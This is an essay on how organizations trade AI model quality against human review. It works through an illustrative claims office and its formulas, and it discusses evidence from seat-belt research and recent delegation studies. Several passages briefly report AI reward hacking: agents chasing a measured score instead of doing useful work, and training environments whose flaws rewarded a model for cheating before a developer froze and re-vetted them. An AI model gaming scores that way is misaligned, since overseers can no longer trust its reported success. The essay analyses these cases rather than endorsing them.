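# Model quality and human oversight: when organizations substitute one for the other

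## What is traded when an organization relies on a better model and checks it less?

An organization that lets an AI model make decisions can limit the harm from its mistakes by using a model that errs less often or by paying people to check its work more closely. Economists treat model quality and human oversight as two inputs to one output, safety, and ask, as they do of any two inputs, whether an organization that gets more of one will want less of the other. Managers face this question when a better model arrives and the budget for reviewers is up for renewal.

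Suppose an insurance office uses a language model to propose whether to pay or refuse each household claim, and a reviewer checks each proposal before the letter goes out. The office is imaginary and its numbers are illustrative. It handles N claims a month, at first 10,000. The model gets a share p of them wrong, and a better model is one with a lower p on the office's own claims. The reviewer spends m minutes on each claim, and a minute costs c = $1. An error the reviewer misses costs the office L = $1,000 in reopened files, refunds and lost customers. The total cost to everyone, including the office, is H = $3,000, because errors also harm customers, such as a family left with a leaking roof after its claim is wrongly refused.

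A reviewer who spends m minutes on a claim catches a share 1 − exp(−αm) of the model's errors, called the catch rate. Here α, the reviewer's skill per minute, is 0.5, so the reviewer finds 39 percent of the errors in the first minute and 39 percent of the remaining errors in each further minute. After eight minutes the reviewer has found 98 percent. The share of claims that go out wrong is then p × exp(−αm), and the residual harm, the expected harm per claim that remains after review, is p × H × exp(−αm).

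That expression is a simple safety production function. It relates model quality and oversight to a level of safety, much as an ordinary production function relates labour and machinery to the goods they produce. It assumes that review never spoils a correct decision and that α stays the same when the office changes models. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the errors a better model still makes may be the ones people find hardest to see.

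### Substitutes and complements

The marginal value of an input is what one more unit of it adds, given what is already in place. Suppose p is 10 percent and review costs $1 a minute. The first minute of review saves the office about $39 a claim in expected losses, and the eighth saves $1.19. The ninth would save the office only 72 cents, so it stops at eight. The ninth would save everyone together $2.16, so an office that counted H instead of L would keep reviewing. If a new model lowers p to 2 percent, the eighth minute still costs $1 but saves the office only 24 cents.

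Two inputs are substitutes when more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, as a good raincoat makes an umbrella less useful. They are complements when more of one raises the marginal value of the other, as tyres that grip make strong brakes more useful. In the claims office as described, model quality and review are substitutes. A better model reduces the value of review, and longer review also reduces the value of a better model. Cutting the error rate from 10 to 2 percent is worth $29 a claim if the office reviews for two minutes, but only $1.47 if it reviews for eight.

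When people say that humans and AI complement each other, they usually mean that the pair does better than either alone. In economics, two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Without review, the 10-percent model sends out 1,000 wrong decisions a month; with eight minutes of review, about 18 get through. The model and reviewers work well together, but they are still substitutes because a better model makes review less valuable. A manager who expects a better model to need more reviewers because people and AI are complementary has confused the two meanings, either of which can be true without the other.

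"Substitution" can also mean replacing employees with AI. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare the risk-adjusted costs of AI agents and employees to model when a firm should give a task to an agent. Their results depend on the cost of AI capability growing no faster than the cost of human skill, which they present as a modelling assumption, not an established fact. Their paper is about who should do the work. In the claims office, the model already does it, and the remaining decision is how many minutes people spend looking for its mistakes.

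### Spending per case, total spending and the catch rate

"The office has cut oversight" can refer to three quantities: what it spends on checking each claim (c × m), what it spends on checking altogether (c × m × N), and how much the checking finds. One can fall without the others falling. For example, the office might adopt the better model, shorten review to five minutes, and take on twice as many claims because each now costs less to handle.

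| Month | p | m | N | Checking cost per claim | Total checking cost | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Residual harm per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 8 | 10,000 | $8 | $80,000 | 98% | 18 | $5.49 |
| Better model, more claims | 2% | 5 | 20,000 | $5 | $100,000 | 92% | 33 | $4.93 |
| Better model, more claims, α down to 0.25 | 2% | 5 | 20,000 | $5 | $100,000 | 71% | 115 | $17.19 |

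With the better model, the office spends less on reviewing each claim but more on review in total. The oversight budget grows by a quarter while reviewers have three minutes less per file, so an executive and a reviewer could give opposite accounts of the change and both be accurate. In the last row, spending does not change, but the number of errors that get through more than triples because each minute of review now finds half as much as the formula assumed. Tracking spending alone would not reveal this.

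The better model also lowers the harm per claim but raises the total from about $55,000 a month to about $99,000, because there are now twice as many claims. Legal economists distinguish the care level, how carefully someone handles each instance of an activity, from the activity level, how much of it they do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of driving, where miles driven are the activity and caution per mile is the care. In the office, m belongs to care and N to activity. Trout concentrates on care because insurers find it harder to assess from outside. It is also harder to assess in a claims office, where anyone can count letters but hardly anyone can see how closely a reviewer read. Whether the higher total is a worse outcome depends on where the extra claims came from. If another firm's clerks used to decide them and made mistakes of their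 own, the table leaves out the harm from those mistakes, which no longer occur.

### Risk compensation

The office in the table used part of the gain from a better model to spend less on review. Economists have argued for fifty years over whether drivers make a similar trade when cars become safer. Risk compensation means taking less care because something else has made an activity safer, which offsets part or all of the gain. The modern dispute began with a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, of the 1966 US rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Peltzman, recounts how a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and found no benefit. Further work suggested this was because the rules had led to more accidents that were less harmful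 on average, leaving the number of drivers killed unchanged. On Peltzman's account, faster driving also hurt more pedestrians and cyclists.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes a driver who values both safety and "driving intensity", which covers speed, tailgating and chances taken at junctions. An airbag makes every level of intensity less dangerous, so the driver gives up less safety by driving more intensely. The driver can take the whole gain as safety, take it all as quicker trips, or split it. The theory also allows the driver to end up less safe than before, so the size of the offset has to be measured. The claims office faces a similar choice, with money in place of speed. A fall in p lowers the expected losses from short reviews, and the claimants, who bear the $2,000 difference between L and H, are in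 the position of Peltzman's pedestrians.

Later research gives little support to a full offset. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in their time series, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases but accept the basic theory. That is generous to the theory, because Robertson also rejected its account of driver behaviour. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory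 Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed belt use across all US jurisdictions and found no significant support for compensating behaviour. They did find that belts save fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had assumed.

The best-known modern evidence for a large offset comes from Winston and colleagues. Earlier tests had mostly used state or national totals, which cannot show who buys safer cars. Winston and colleagues instead surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to accident records for 1992 to 1996. During that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, and neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers conclude that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips.

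The estimates are too imprecise to give that conclusion much support. The sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Winston and colleagues estimate that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 points, and they say in a footnote that they can reject neither a partial nor a complete offset. The data are about as consistent with no offset, because the 40 percent cut that they take as the engineers' forecast is within one standard error of the estimate. Elsewhere in the paper, the engineers' figure for injuries is 20 percent, and against that benchmark the estimate shows no offset.

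Seat-belt laws offer a firmer test, because states passed them at different times. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, find 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants under primary laws, which let police stop a car solely because someone is unbelted. Deaths would not have fallen if riskier driving had fully offset the belts' protection. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, nonetheless read the wider literature as favouring Peltzman's side. They note that crash tests and studies of police reports credit belts with cutting deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole populations put the figure near 10 percent, and they attribute much of the gap to methods that ignore how drivers respond. Some of it surely has other sources. Careful people are more likely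 to buckle up, which makes belts look more effective in police reports. A law also saves lives only by getting more people to wear belts, so its effect is smaller than the protection a belt gives each wearer. The evidence still supports a partial offset, whose size varies with the device and the driver. An organization that buys a better model can therefore reasonably expect some loss of care, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

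### A decision to check less, and inattention

Unlike a driver, a firm can calculate how much checking to do. If the claims office works out that the sixth minute of review costs $1 and saves it 65 cents, and cuts review to five minutes, it has decided to check less, and by its own accounts the decision is correct. (Finding the cost-minimizing number of minutes in general requires a separate formula.) The decision shows up in rosters, budgets and written instructions. An outsider who thinks the office checks too little can object to its arithmetic, and in particular to its use of L where it should use H.

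In the last row of the table, the catch rate falls without anyone choosing to lower it. Reviewers still spend five minutes on each claim, but α has fallen, perhaps because they have seen so many correct proposals in a row that they no longer read closely. This harms the office as well as its claimants. The office's own expected loss per claim rises from $1.64 to $5.73 without its knowledge. Road research also distinguishes deliberate risk-taking from inattention. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used individual accident reports and found that both aggressive and merely inattentive driving are likely to increase as the driving environment gets safer. A theory in which drivers weigh speed against safety explains speeding more easily than inattention, which is mostly not a choice.

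The remedies differ too. Making the office pay more for its errors changes a decision based on L, but it does little directly for a reviewer whose attention has slipped until the office measures what its reviewers miss. The boundary is not sharp, though. A manager who suspects that reviewers are skimming but doesn't check because the answer might cost money has made a choice about α.

A third possibility is that nobody decides anything and m is left over from an earlier model. This is probably common, because the inputs change at different speeds. Developers release better models within months, but hiring and training a reviewer can take just as long, a contract with an outside review firm may run for years, and laws change more slowly still. US federal law required belts in new cars in 1968. According to Maheshri and Winston, no state required anyone to wear one until New York did in 1985,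 when about a fifth of Americans were doing so. An office that gets the 2-percent model and keeps its eight-minute reviews spends an unnecessary $3 a claim to avoid $1.28 of its own losses. This is wasteful for the office, although the longer reviews prevent $3.83 of harm in total. The opposite mismatch costs more. Suppose the office has already moved to five minutes and let the spare reviewers go, and then a storm brings in a kind of claim that the model handles badly, with p back at 10 percent. Residual harm on those claims is $24.63 each, against $5.49 with eight-minute reviews, and it stays there until the office notices and hires again.

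## When does a cost-minimizing firm check less as its model improves?

The claims office pays for review, and it pays for the errors that review misses. Leaving aside the price of the model for now, its expected cost per claim is

cm + pL × exp(−αm)

The first part grows by a dollar with every minute. The second part starts at pL, which is $100 with the 10-percent model, and shrinks as the reviewer finds errors. An office that wants the lowest total keeps reviewing as long as a further moment of review saves more than it costs. The saving per minute is αpL × exp(−αm), the rate at which the second part shrinks. Setting this equal to c and solving for m gives the best review time:

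m* = (1/α) × ln(αpL/c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If αpL/c is below 1, even the first moment of review costs more than it saves, so the formula gives a negative time and the office should not review at all. With the base values, αL/c is 500, so m* = 2 × ln(500p), and review stops once p falls to 0.2 percent. These numbers are illustrative.

| p | Best review time | Catch rate | Review cost per claim | Office's residual loss | Office's total cost | Residual harm to everyone |
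|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 min | 98% | $7.82 | $2.00 | $9.82 | $6.00 |
| 5% | 6.4 min | 96% | $6.44 | $2.00 | $8.44 | $6.00 |
| 2% | 4.6 min | 90% | $4.61 | $2.00 | $6.61 | $6.00 |
| 1% | 3.2 min | 80% | $3.22 | $2.00 | $5.22 | $6.00 |
| 0.5% | 1.8 min | 60% | $1.83 | $2.00 | $3.83 | $6.00 |
| 0.2% | none | 0% | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.1% | none | 0% | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

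The residual loss stays at $2 a claim from the first row to the sixth, although the model's error rate falls by a factor of fifty. The reviewer removes the remaining expected loss at a continuous rate of 50 percent a minute, which comes to 39 percent over a full minute because the remaining loss keeps shrinking. A minute of review costs $1, so continuing is worthwhile only while at least $2 of expected loss remains. The office therefore always stops with $2 left, or c/α in general, whatever the model's initial error rate.

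Moving from the 10-percent to the 1-percent model saves the office $4.61 a claim, all from spending 4.6 fewer minutes on review. Claimants gain nothing, because about 20 wrong letters in every 10,000 go out under either model. Had the office kept its 7.8 minutes of review, only two would have gone out and residual harm would have been 60 cents a claim, but the office's own costs would have been $2.80 higher. In the seat-belt dispute this would be called a full offset, and it happens even though the office calculates its own losses correctly. The harm the office does not bear is a separate problem that adds to this one. A better model makes the letters safer only after review has stopped. Until then, a more skilled reviewer or a cheaper minute of review is what lowers the residual loss.

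### Percentages and dollars

A minute of review removes the same percentage of the remaining risk with every model, but the office pays for that minute in dollars, and the dollar value of the risk removed falls as the model improves. The first minute is worth about $39 with the 10-percent model, $3.93 with the 1-percent model and 39 cents with the 0.1-percent model. This drop in value makes model quality and review substitutes.

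Whether review gets shorter as the model improves can therefore depend on the target a manager sets. An office that tells reviewers to catch 90 percent of errors needs 4.6 minutes a claim with every model, so harm falls in proportion to the model's error rate. An office that caps the share of wrong letters shortens review each time the model improves. The cost-minimizing office behaves exactly like one with a cap, which is 0.2 percent of letters at the base values.

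The calculation holds α, L and the number of claims fixed, but a better model may change all of them. For instance, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, so checking a highly accurate system can become more expensive.

### Other catch rates

The exponential curve is convenient, but nobody has shown that reviewers follow it. Suppose instead that the catch rate is some other function φ(m) that starts at zero and rises with review time at a decreasing pace. The best review time then satisfies pL × φ′(m) = c, where φ′ is the extra share of the model's errors caught per additional minute. If p falls, φ′ must be larger to keep the two sides equal, and φ′ is larger earlier in the review, so the office reviews for less time. This holds even without diminishing returns, because a lower p reduces the payoff from every additional minute whatever the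 shape of the curve. The office also stops reviewing altogether once p is low enough, which requires only that the first moments of review find errors at a finite rate.

The constant $2 is fragile. Putting the condition for the best review time back into the residual loss gives

residual loss = c ÷ (share of the remaining errors found per minute)

with the share taken at the moment the reviewer stops. Under the exponential curve this share is always α. If it falls as review goes on, because the easy errors go first, a better model lets the office stop earlier, when reviewers are still finding errors quickly, and the residual loss falls. If the share rises, the residual loss rises as the model improves.

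Both cases are possible with ordinary diminishing returns. An example of the first is the inverse-linear curve, 1 − 1/(1 + αm), which *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses alongside the exponential one. An example of the second is a reviewer who works through a ten-minute checklist, starting with the most error-prone items, and has seen everything by the end, so the catch rate after m minutes is 1 − (1 − m/10)².

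| p | Exponential: time, residual loss | Inverse-linear: time, residual loss | Ten-minute checklist: time, residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 min, $2.00 | 12.1 min, $14.14 | 9.5 min, $0.25 |
| 2% | 4.6 min, $2.00 | 4.3 min, $6.32 | 7.5 min, $1.25 |
| 1% | 3.2 min, $2.00 | 2.5 min, $4.47 | 5.0 min, $2.50 |
| 0.5% | 1.8 min, $2.00 | 1.2 min, $3.16 | none, $5.00 |
| 0.2% | none, $2.00 | none, $2.00 | none, $2.00 |

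Review time falls in every column. With the inverse-linear curve, the reduction in review offsets only part of the safety gain, much as in the road evidence. With the checklist, cutting the model's error rate from 10 to 1 percent multiplies the office's residual loss and the harm to claimants by ten. The office's total cost still falls, from $9.75 to $7.50 a claim, so it has no reason to object. To predict whether a better model will make its decisions safer, an organization therefore needs to know how quickly its reviewers are still finding errors when they stop, which few are likely to have measured.

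*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models detection quite differently but reaches a similar conclusion about substitution, with an exception. It treats the human and an automated checker as two sources of evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error, and the organization chooses how much human skill to maintain. If the organization tolerates false alarms on more than 2.28 percent of sound work, better evidence from the checker lowers the value of an extra unit of skill at every level of evidence. Under a stricter limit, the checker's evidence and human skill become complements over a range where detection is below one half. Raising an alarm then requires a strong case, so a little evidence achieves almost nothing and each piece makes the next more useful. Even under the stricter limit, a better checker lowers investment in skill if it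 already finds at least half of the errors without specialist help.

The modeled organization foresees that unused skill will decay and still lets it decay. In a numerical example, a more informative checker raises error detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. The organization then pays for no routine practice, so when the checker first fails, staff find only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent with the less informative checker. The expected cost is still lower because failures are infrequent enough. These figures come from chosen parameters, not from data on an actual workplace.

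### When a worker can also do the task by hand

In the claims office, every claim goes through the AI model, and only the length of the review can vary. Many workers have more options. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it and pass the result on unchecked. The worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate and how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into checking them. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task with their usual chance of getting it right. Both the worker and the institution weigh success against effort, but the institution loses more from failure and bears only part of the worker's effort.

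The gain from delegating is proportional to the number of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task leaves the worker slightly better off, delegating every task is best. A small improvement in the AI, or in the worker's skill at checking, can turn a slight loss per task into a slight gain, and the worker then switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything. Huang and colleagues show that this result holds for any catch curve with diminishing returns to checking, provided that the cost of effort rises and payoffs are proportional to the share delegated.

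With their default numbers, a worker succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts 30 percent of the worker's effort as its own cost. Suppose that doing a task by hand takes this worker one unit of effort, and that the worker checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating saves one unit but loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 in expected value, so the worker does everything by hand. If the institution then buys an AI that succeeds 70 percent of the time, delegating loses only 14 × 0.05 = 0.7, and the worker delegates everything.

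When the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75 to 70 percent. The institution loses 1.3 units per task through the extra failures and recovers 0.3 through the effort saved, so its payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2, below the 6.4 that Huang and colleagues set as their example of a pass mark. The worker knows the AI's success rate and chooses correctly given their own stakes, which are smaller than the institution's. If the AI still succeeded 65 percent of the time but the worker believed the figure was 70, the worker would make the same switch and the institution's payoff would drop further, to 4.9.

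Better checking skill can lower the success rate in the same way. By the paper's formulas, a worker with the same manual cost who uses the original 65-percent AI switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything at a skill of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Just above that point, the worker checks at about three-quarters of full effort and catches roughly 35 percent of the AI's errors, so the success rate falls from 75 to 74 percent. A little more skill makes up the loss, and the AI clearly benefits the institution when workers check well.

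The jump occurs at the switch between manual and delegated work. A worker who has already delegated reduces checking smoothly to zero as it loses value, just as the claims office does. The result therefore doesn't predict a sudden collapse of review in an office where no clerks still decide claims by hand. Review can still collapse suddenly if it has a fixed startup time. Suppose a claims reviewer must spend two minutes reading the file before finding any errors, and the exponential curve starts only then. It is then best to review for more than two minutes or not at all. When p falls to about 0.63 percent, the best review time drops from 4.3 minutes to zero, and residual harm rises from $6 to about $19 a claim.

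Proportional payoffs are also a strong assumption. If tasks differ in difficulty, each kind can reach the threshold at a different time, so the overall change will look more gradual than the change in any one kind. Huang and colleagues test a version with mixed difficulty and find that the regions of gain and loss persist.

Huang and colleagues apply their model to only a small amount of real data. They take one clinician from a published set of chest X-ray readings and count a case as correct only if the reading matches the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was correct on 44.7 percent of 38 cases, the AI on 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5 percent, in about a third less time. They infer from this that the clinician catches 9.3 percent of the AI's errors, and that the best choice would be to read the images without the AI. But the clinician with the AI was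 correct on only one more case than the AI alone (15 versus 14), so the estimated catch rate rests on that one case. Huang and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration of how to apply the model, and it should be treated only as that.

### How much model quality to buy

So far the office has not chosen p, as when a developer releases a new model at the old price. But an organization can often choose p by paying for a larger model or by training one further on its own cases. If the office adjusts its review time, halving p saves it $1.39 a claim, whether p falls from 10 to 5 percent or from 1 to 0.5 percent. Without reviewers, the first halving would save $50 a claim and the second $5, so the office would be willing to pay far more for a better model.

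Suppose that a model with a 10 percent error rate costs 10 cents a claim and that the price doubles each time the error rate halves. Going from 1 to 0.5 percent costs an extra $1.00 a claim, which is worth paying, but going from 0.5 to 0.25 percent costs an extra $2.00, which is not. The office therefore buys the 0.5 percent model and reviews each claim for 1.8 minutes. If it could not review at all, it would buy a model with an error rate of about 0.32 percent, and residual harm to claimants would rise from $6.00 to $9.49 a claim. If the price of every model fell by 60 percent, the reviewing office would buy a 0.2 percent model and stop reviewing. As prices fell toward that point, it would again save money by cutting review time.

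Some evidence supports the steep price in this example. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to build for a task and leaves people to do whatever the system cannot. To measure the cost of accuracy, they trained image-recognition models in 80 configurations that varied the amount of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted a curve to the resulting 4,000 observations. The curve gives the share of human working time that a system of each size would save.

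| Task | Share of labour saved, small system | Share saved, medium system | Effect of 1% more of every input, small | Effect of 1% more of every input, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% | 0.85% | 0.16% |

The medium system uses four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large. On the simple task, this saves less than 11 more percentage points of labour. A firm compares the cost of each further point with the wages it saves and often stops before the system can do the whole job, which Li and colleagues call partial automation. When each firm has to build its own system, they estimate that automation is cost-effective for 10.8 percent of the wages spent on visual work that AI could technically do, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. Because development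 costs are fixed, large firms do nearly all of this automation, and more than 99.99 percent of firms automate nothing.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often a lasting outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. By their figures, that depends on who pays for development. If one system could serve every firm in the United States that has the same task, the share of these wages under full automation would rise to 95.8 percent. A claims office that rents a language model is closer to that situation than to building its own, because the developer spreads the cost of quality over all its customers. This weakens the argument that rising costs will preserve a role for reviewers, although the office would still have to pay to adapt the model to its own claims.

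Li and colleagues' model also leaves out most of what makes review valuable. It sets the required accuracy at the typical accuracy of human workers, as reported in a survey of 3,778 people, and counts no benefit from exceeding it and no loss from particular errors. In the model, people finish the work the AI leaves undone but do not look for its mistakes. Because the model assumes that AI and labour are perfect substitutes in reaching the required accuracy, its results are not evidence that they are. The study does contribute a measured cost curve for fairly small vision models, in which cost rises faster at higher accuracy. Under their more favourable assumption about AI costs, Banerjee and Singh find abrupt workforce transitions in some of their results. For a firm deciding how far to replace review with better models, the shape of the cost curve matters as much as the shape of the catch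 curve, and it is less well measured outside image recognition.

A firm that chooses both how much AI to install and how much to spend on checking it does not automatically check too little. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners make both choices. Verification, such as hidden tests that catch software that only appears to run correctly, keeps AI agents from chasing a measured score at the expense of useful work. With capacity held fixed and no risk common to all firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare in this model. Welfare would also rise if firms instead paid for extra verification by installing slightly less AI. Better control would make up for the smaller capacity, so useful output would stay about the same while the agents diverted less capacity to the score.

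## When does a better model call for more oversight?

The claims office shortens its reviews when the model improves because its calculation lowers only p. But managers may well give a much better model more cases, or cases where a mistake costs more, and the mistakes it still makes may be hard for reviewers to see. The formula for the best review time, m* = (1/α) × ln(αpL/c), gives the size of each effect. The table uses illustrative numbers, starting from 100,000 claims a month.

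| Case | p | Claims a month | L | α | Best review time | Total review minutes | Office's residual loss per claim | Office's total residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 100,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 | 7.8 min | 782,000 | $2 | $200,000 |
| Better model, nothing else changes | 1% | 100,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 | 3.2 min | 322,000 | $2 | $200,000 |
| Better model, more claims | 1% | 300,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 | 3.2 min | 966,000 | $2 | $600,000 |
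| Better model, higher stakes | 1% | 100,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | 7.8 min | 782,000 | $2 | $200,000 |
| Better model, errors harder to spot | 1% | 100,000 | $1,000 | 0.2 | 3.5 min | 347,000 | $5 | $500,000 |

### More claims

The better model cuts the office's cost for reviews and errors from $9.82 to $5.22 a claim. If the office then takes on three times as many claims, its reviewers work 966,000 minutes a month instead of 782,000, although review time per claim falls by more than half. The residual loss stays at $2 a claim, so the total triples. The number of wrong letters also triples, from 200 to 600 a month, and the residual harm to everyone rises from $600,000 to $1.8 million.

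Total review time rises only if the number of claims grows by a factor of more than 2.4. Tripling the number of claims would be a strong response to a 47 percent fall in cost, since claims would have to rise by about 1.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in cost. An insurer cannot control how many storms occur, so it would have to win customers or handle claims for other firms. Volume can grow faster where people decide how much work to give a model, as programmers do when they generate code that colleagues must then review.

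The increase in review time also doesn't last. If claims keep tripling with every tenfold cut in the error rate, total review time peaks at about 997,000 minutes, when the error rate is 1.6 percent, and then falls. At 0.2 percent, the office handles about 650,000 claims a month and reviews none of them.

Hiring may lag behind the growth in claims. If the office triples its claims but keeps its old staff, reviewers have 2.6 minutes for each claim. They catch 73 percent of the errors instead of 80 percent, and 814 wrong letters go out each month. The office saves $183,000 in review costs but loses an extra $214,000 to errors, so even a firm that counts only its own losses should hire.

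### Higher stakes

In the formula, p and L appear only as a product. A model that errs a tenth as often, on claims where each error costs ten times as much, therefore needs the same 7.8 minutes of review. If each error instead cost a hundred times as much, the best review time would rise to 12.4 minutes.

A better model raises the stakes because the office trusts it with claims it used to keep for people, such as houses destroyed by fire, where a wrong refusal might cost the office $10,000. The cost of an error on any given claim stays the same. Ordinary claims still need only 3.2 minutes of review each. If 10,000 large claims join the 100,000 ordinary ones, reviewers work about 400,000 minutes a month, half as much as with the old model. The office would have to add about 59,000 large claims before total review time passed the old level.

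Recorded review hours can rise even if people spend less time on large claims altogether, because clerks who used to decide those claims by hand now review the model's decisions on them. The example assumes that the model errs as rarely on large claims as on small ones. If it gets 5 percent of large claims wrong, the best review time is 11 minutes, longer than the office ever spent on a claim with the old model.

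### Errors that are harder to spot

Now suppose the better model's remaining errors are subtle, and α falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The best review time rises only from 3.2 to 3.5 minutes, but reviewers now miss half of the errors. The residual loss rises from $2 to $5 a claim, and the harm to everyone from $6 to $15. The office's total cost is $8.47 a claim, still below the $9.82 it paid with the old model, so it has a financial reason to keep the new model even though claimants were better off with the old one.

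As errors become harder to detect, the best review time rises and then falls. With p at 1 percent, it peaks at 3.7 minutes when α is about 0.27. If α drops further, reviewers find so little per minute that the office shortens reviews, and at 0.1 it stops reviewing. A manager whose reviewers find nothing could therefore have an excellent model or one with errors that nobody in the office can see.

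Detectability can fall even when the reviewers stay the same. Suppose that nine in ten of the old model's errors are easy to spot, with α at 0.5, and the rest are hard, with α at 0.2. The best review time is 8.5 minutes, and the residual loss is $3.09 a claim. A new model then eliminates all of the easy errors but none of the hard ones. The office cuts review to 3.5 minutes, and its residual loss rises to $5. The new model makes only mistakes that the old one also made, but the number of wrong letters sent rises from 31 to 50 in every 10,000. The longer reviews were worthwhile because they caught easy errors, but they also caught 82 percent of the hard ones, while the shorter reviews catch only half.

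Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, give some idea of how hard a model's errors can be to see. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered 68.9 percent correctly, and a majority vote of the people answered 49.9 percent correctly. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so the people were right on fewer than a third of the questions the model got wrong.

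Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, barely above the model's own 37.7 percent. It rose 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when they were wrong. The participants were not professional reviewers, and in the first test they answered the questions themselves instead of checking the model's answers. The study also used only one model, so it suggests that α can be low but not that α falls as models improve. Testing that would require the same reviewers to check a weaker and a stronger model.

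### What managers say about harder tasks

Giving a model harder work can raise p and L and lower α at once, and managers say that such work needs more human checking. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes an experiment in a quarterly business survey of chief executives of German firms. The survey asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity and randomly assigned each to read about either standardized tasks, such as data maintenance, or tasks that call for judgement, such as complex customer enquiries. The managers then rated from 1 to 5 how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically.

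Managers' average rating of how closely they would check the AI's work was already 4.32 for standardized tasks. Complex tasks raised it by 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.05, among the 1,205 firms with complete answers. Complexity had a much larger effect on whether managers would use AI. Their stated likelihood of using it instead of hiring a junior employee fell by 0.54 points from an average of 3.21. When work gets harder, managers seem to respond mainly by not giving it to AI, and only slightly by planning closer checks. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since a rating of 4.32 leaves little room to rise.

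These ratings are weak evidence about spending, because the scenario had no review budget and managers gave up nothing by choosing "very important." Rost and Stephany also varied the task and not the quality of the model, so their result is about stakes and detectability and doesn't show what a lower p would do. Firms that used more kinds of AI application attached slightly more importance to review, about 0.06 points for each extra kind, but the link may not be causal because firms choose how much AI to use. However, managers' hiring expectations point the other way. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced staff, the people best able to review AI work, partly to oversee the AI. Instead, 24.9 percent expected AI to reduce such hiring, and 10.1 percent expected an increase.

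### Corrections that improve the next model

A reviewer who finds an error stops one wrong letter and also produces an example that can help improve the next model. If each example is worth v dollars, finding an error is worth L + v, and the best review time becomes (1/α) × ln(αp(L + v)/c). If v is $1,000, the office reviews each claim for 1.4 minutes longer than before and stops reviewing when p falls to 0.1 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

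Review still shortens as the model improves, because a better model makes fewer errors to learn from. To keep review at the same length after p falls from 10 to 1 percent, v would have to rise from $1,000 to $19,000. Some rise is plausible, since a correction that repairs a recurring fault is worth more to an office with more claims left to process, but a nineteenfold rise seems unlikely. The value of corrections therefore supports more review at any level of model quality, but on its own it is a poor reason to increase review as the model improves.

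The argument is stronger for a developer, whose checking acts directly on p. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how this works in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for success. The model practices in "environments", which are tasks with scoring rules. If a flaw in a task lets the model score well by cheating, the training rewards cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. People had to rule on each environment that the automated checks flagged, and they began to fall behind. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair.

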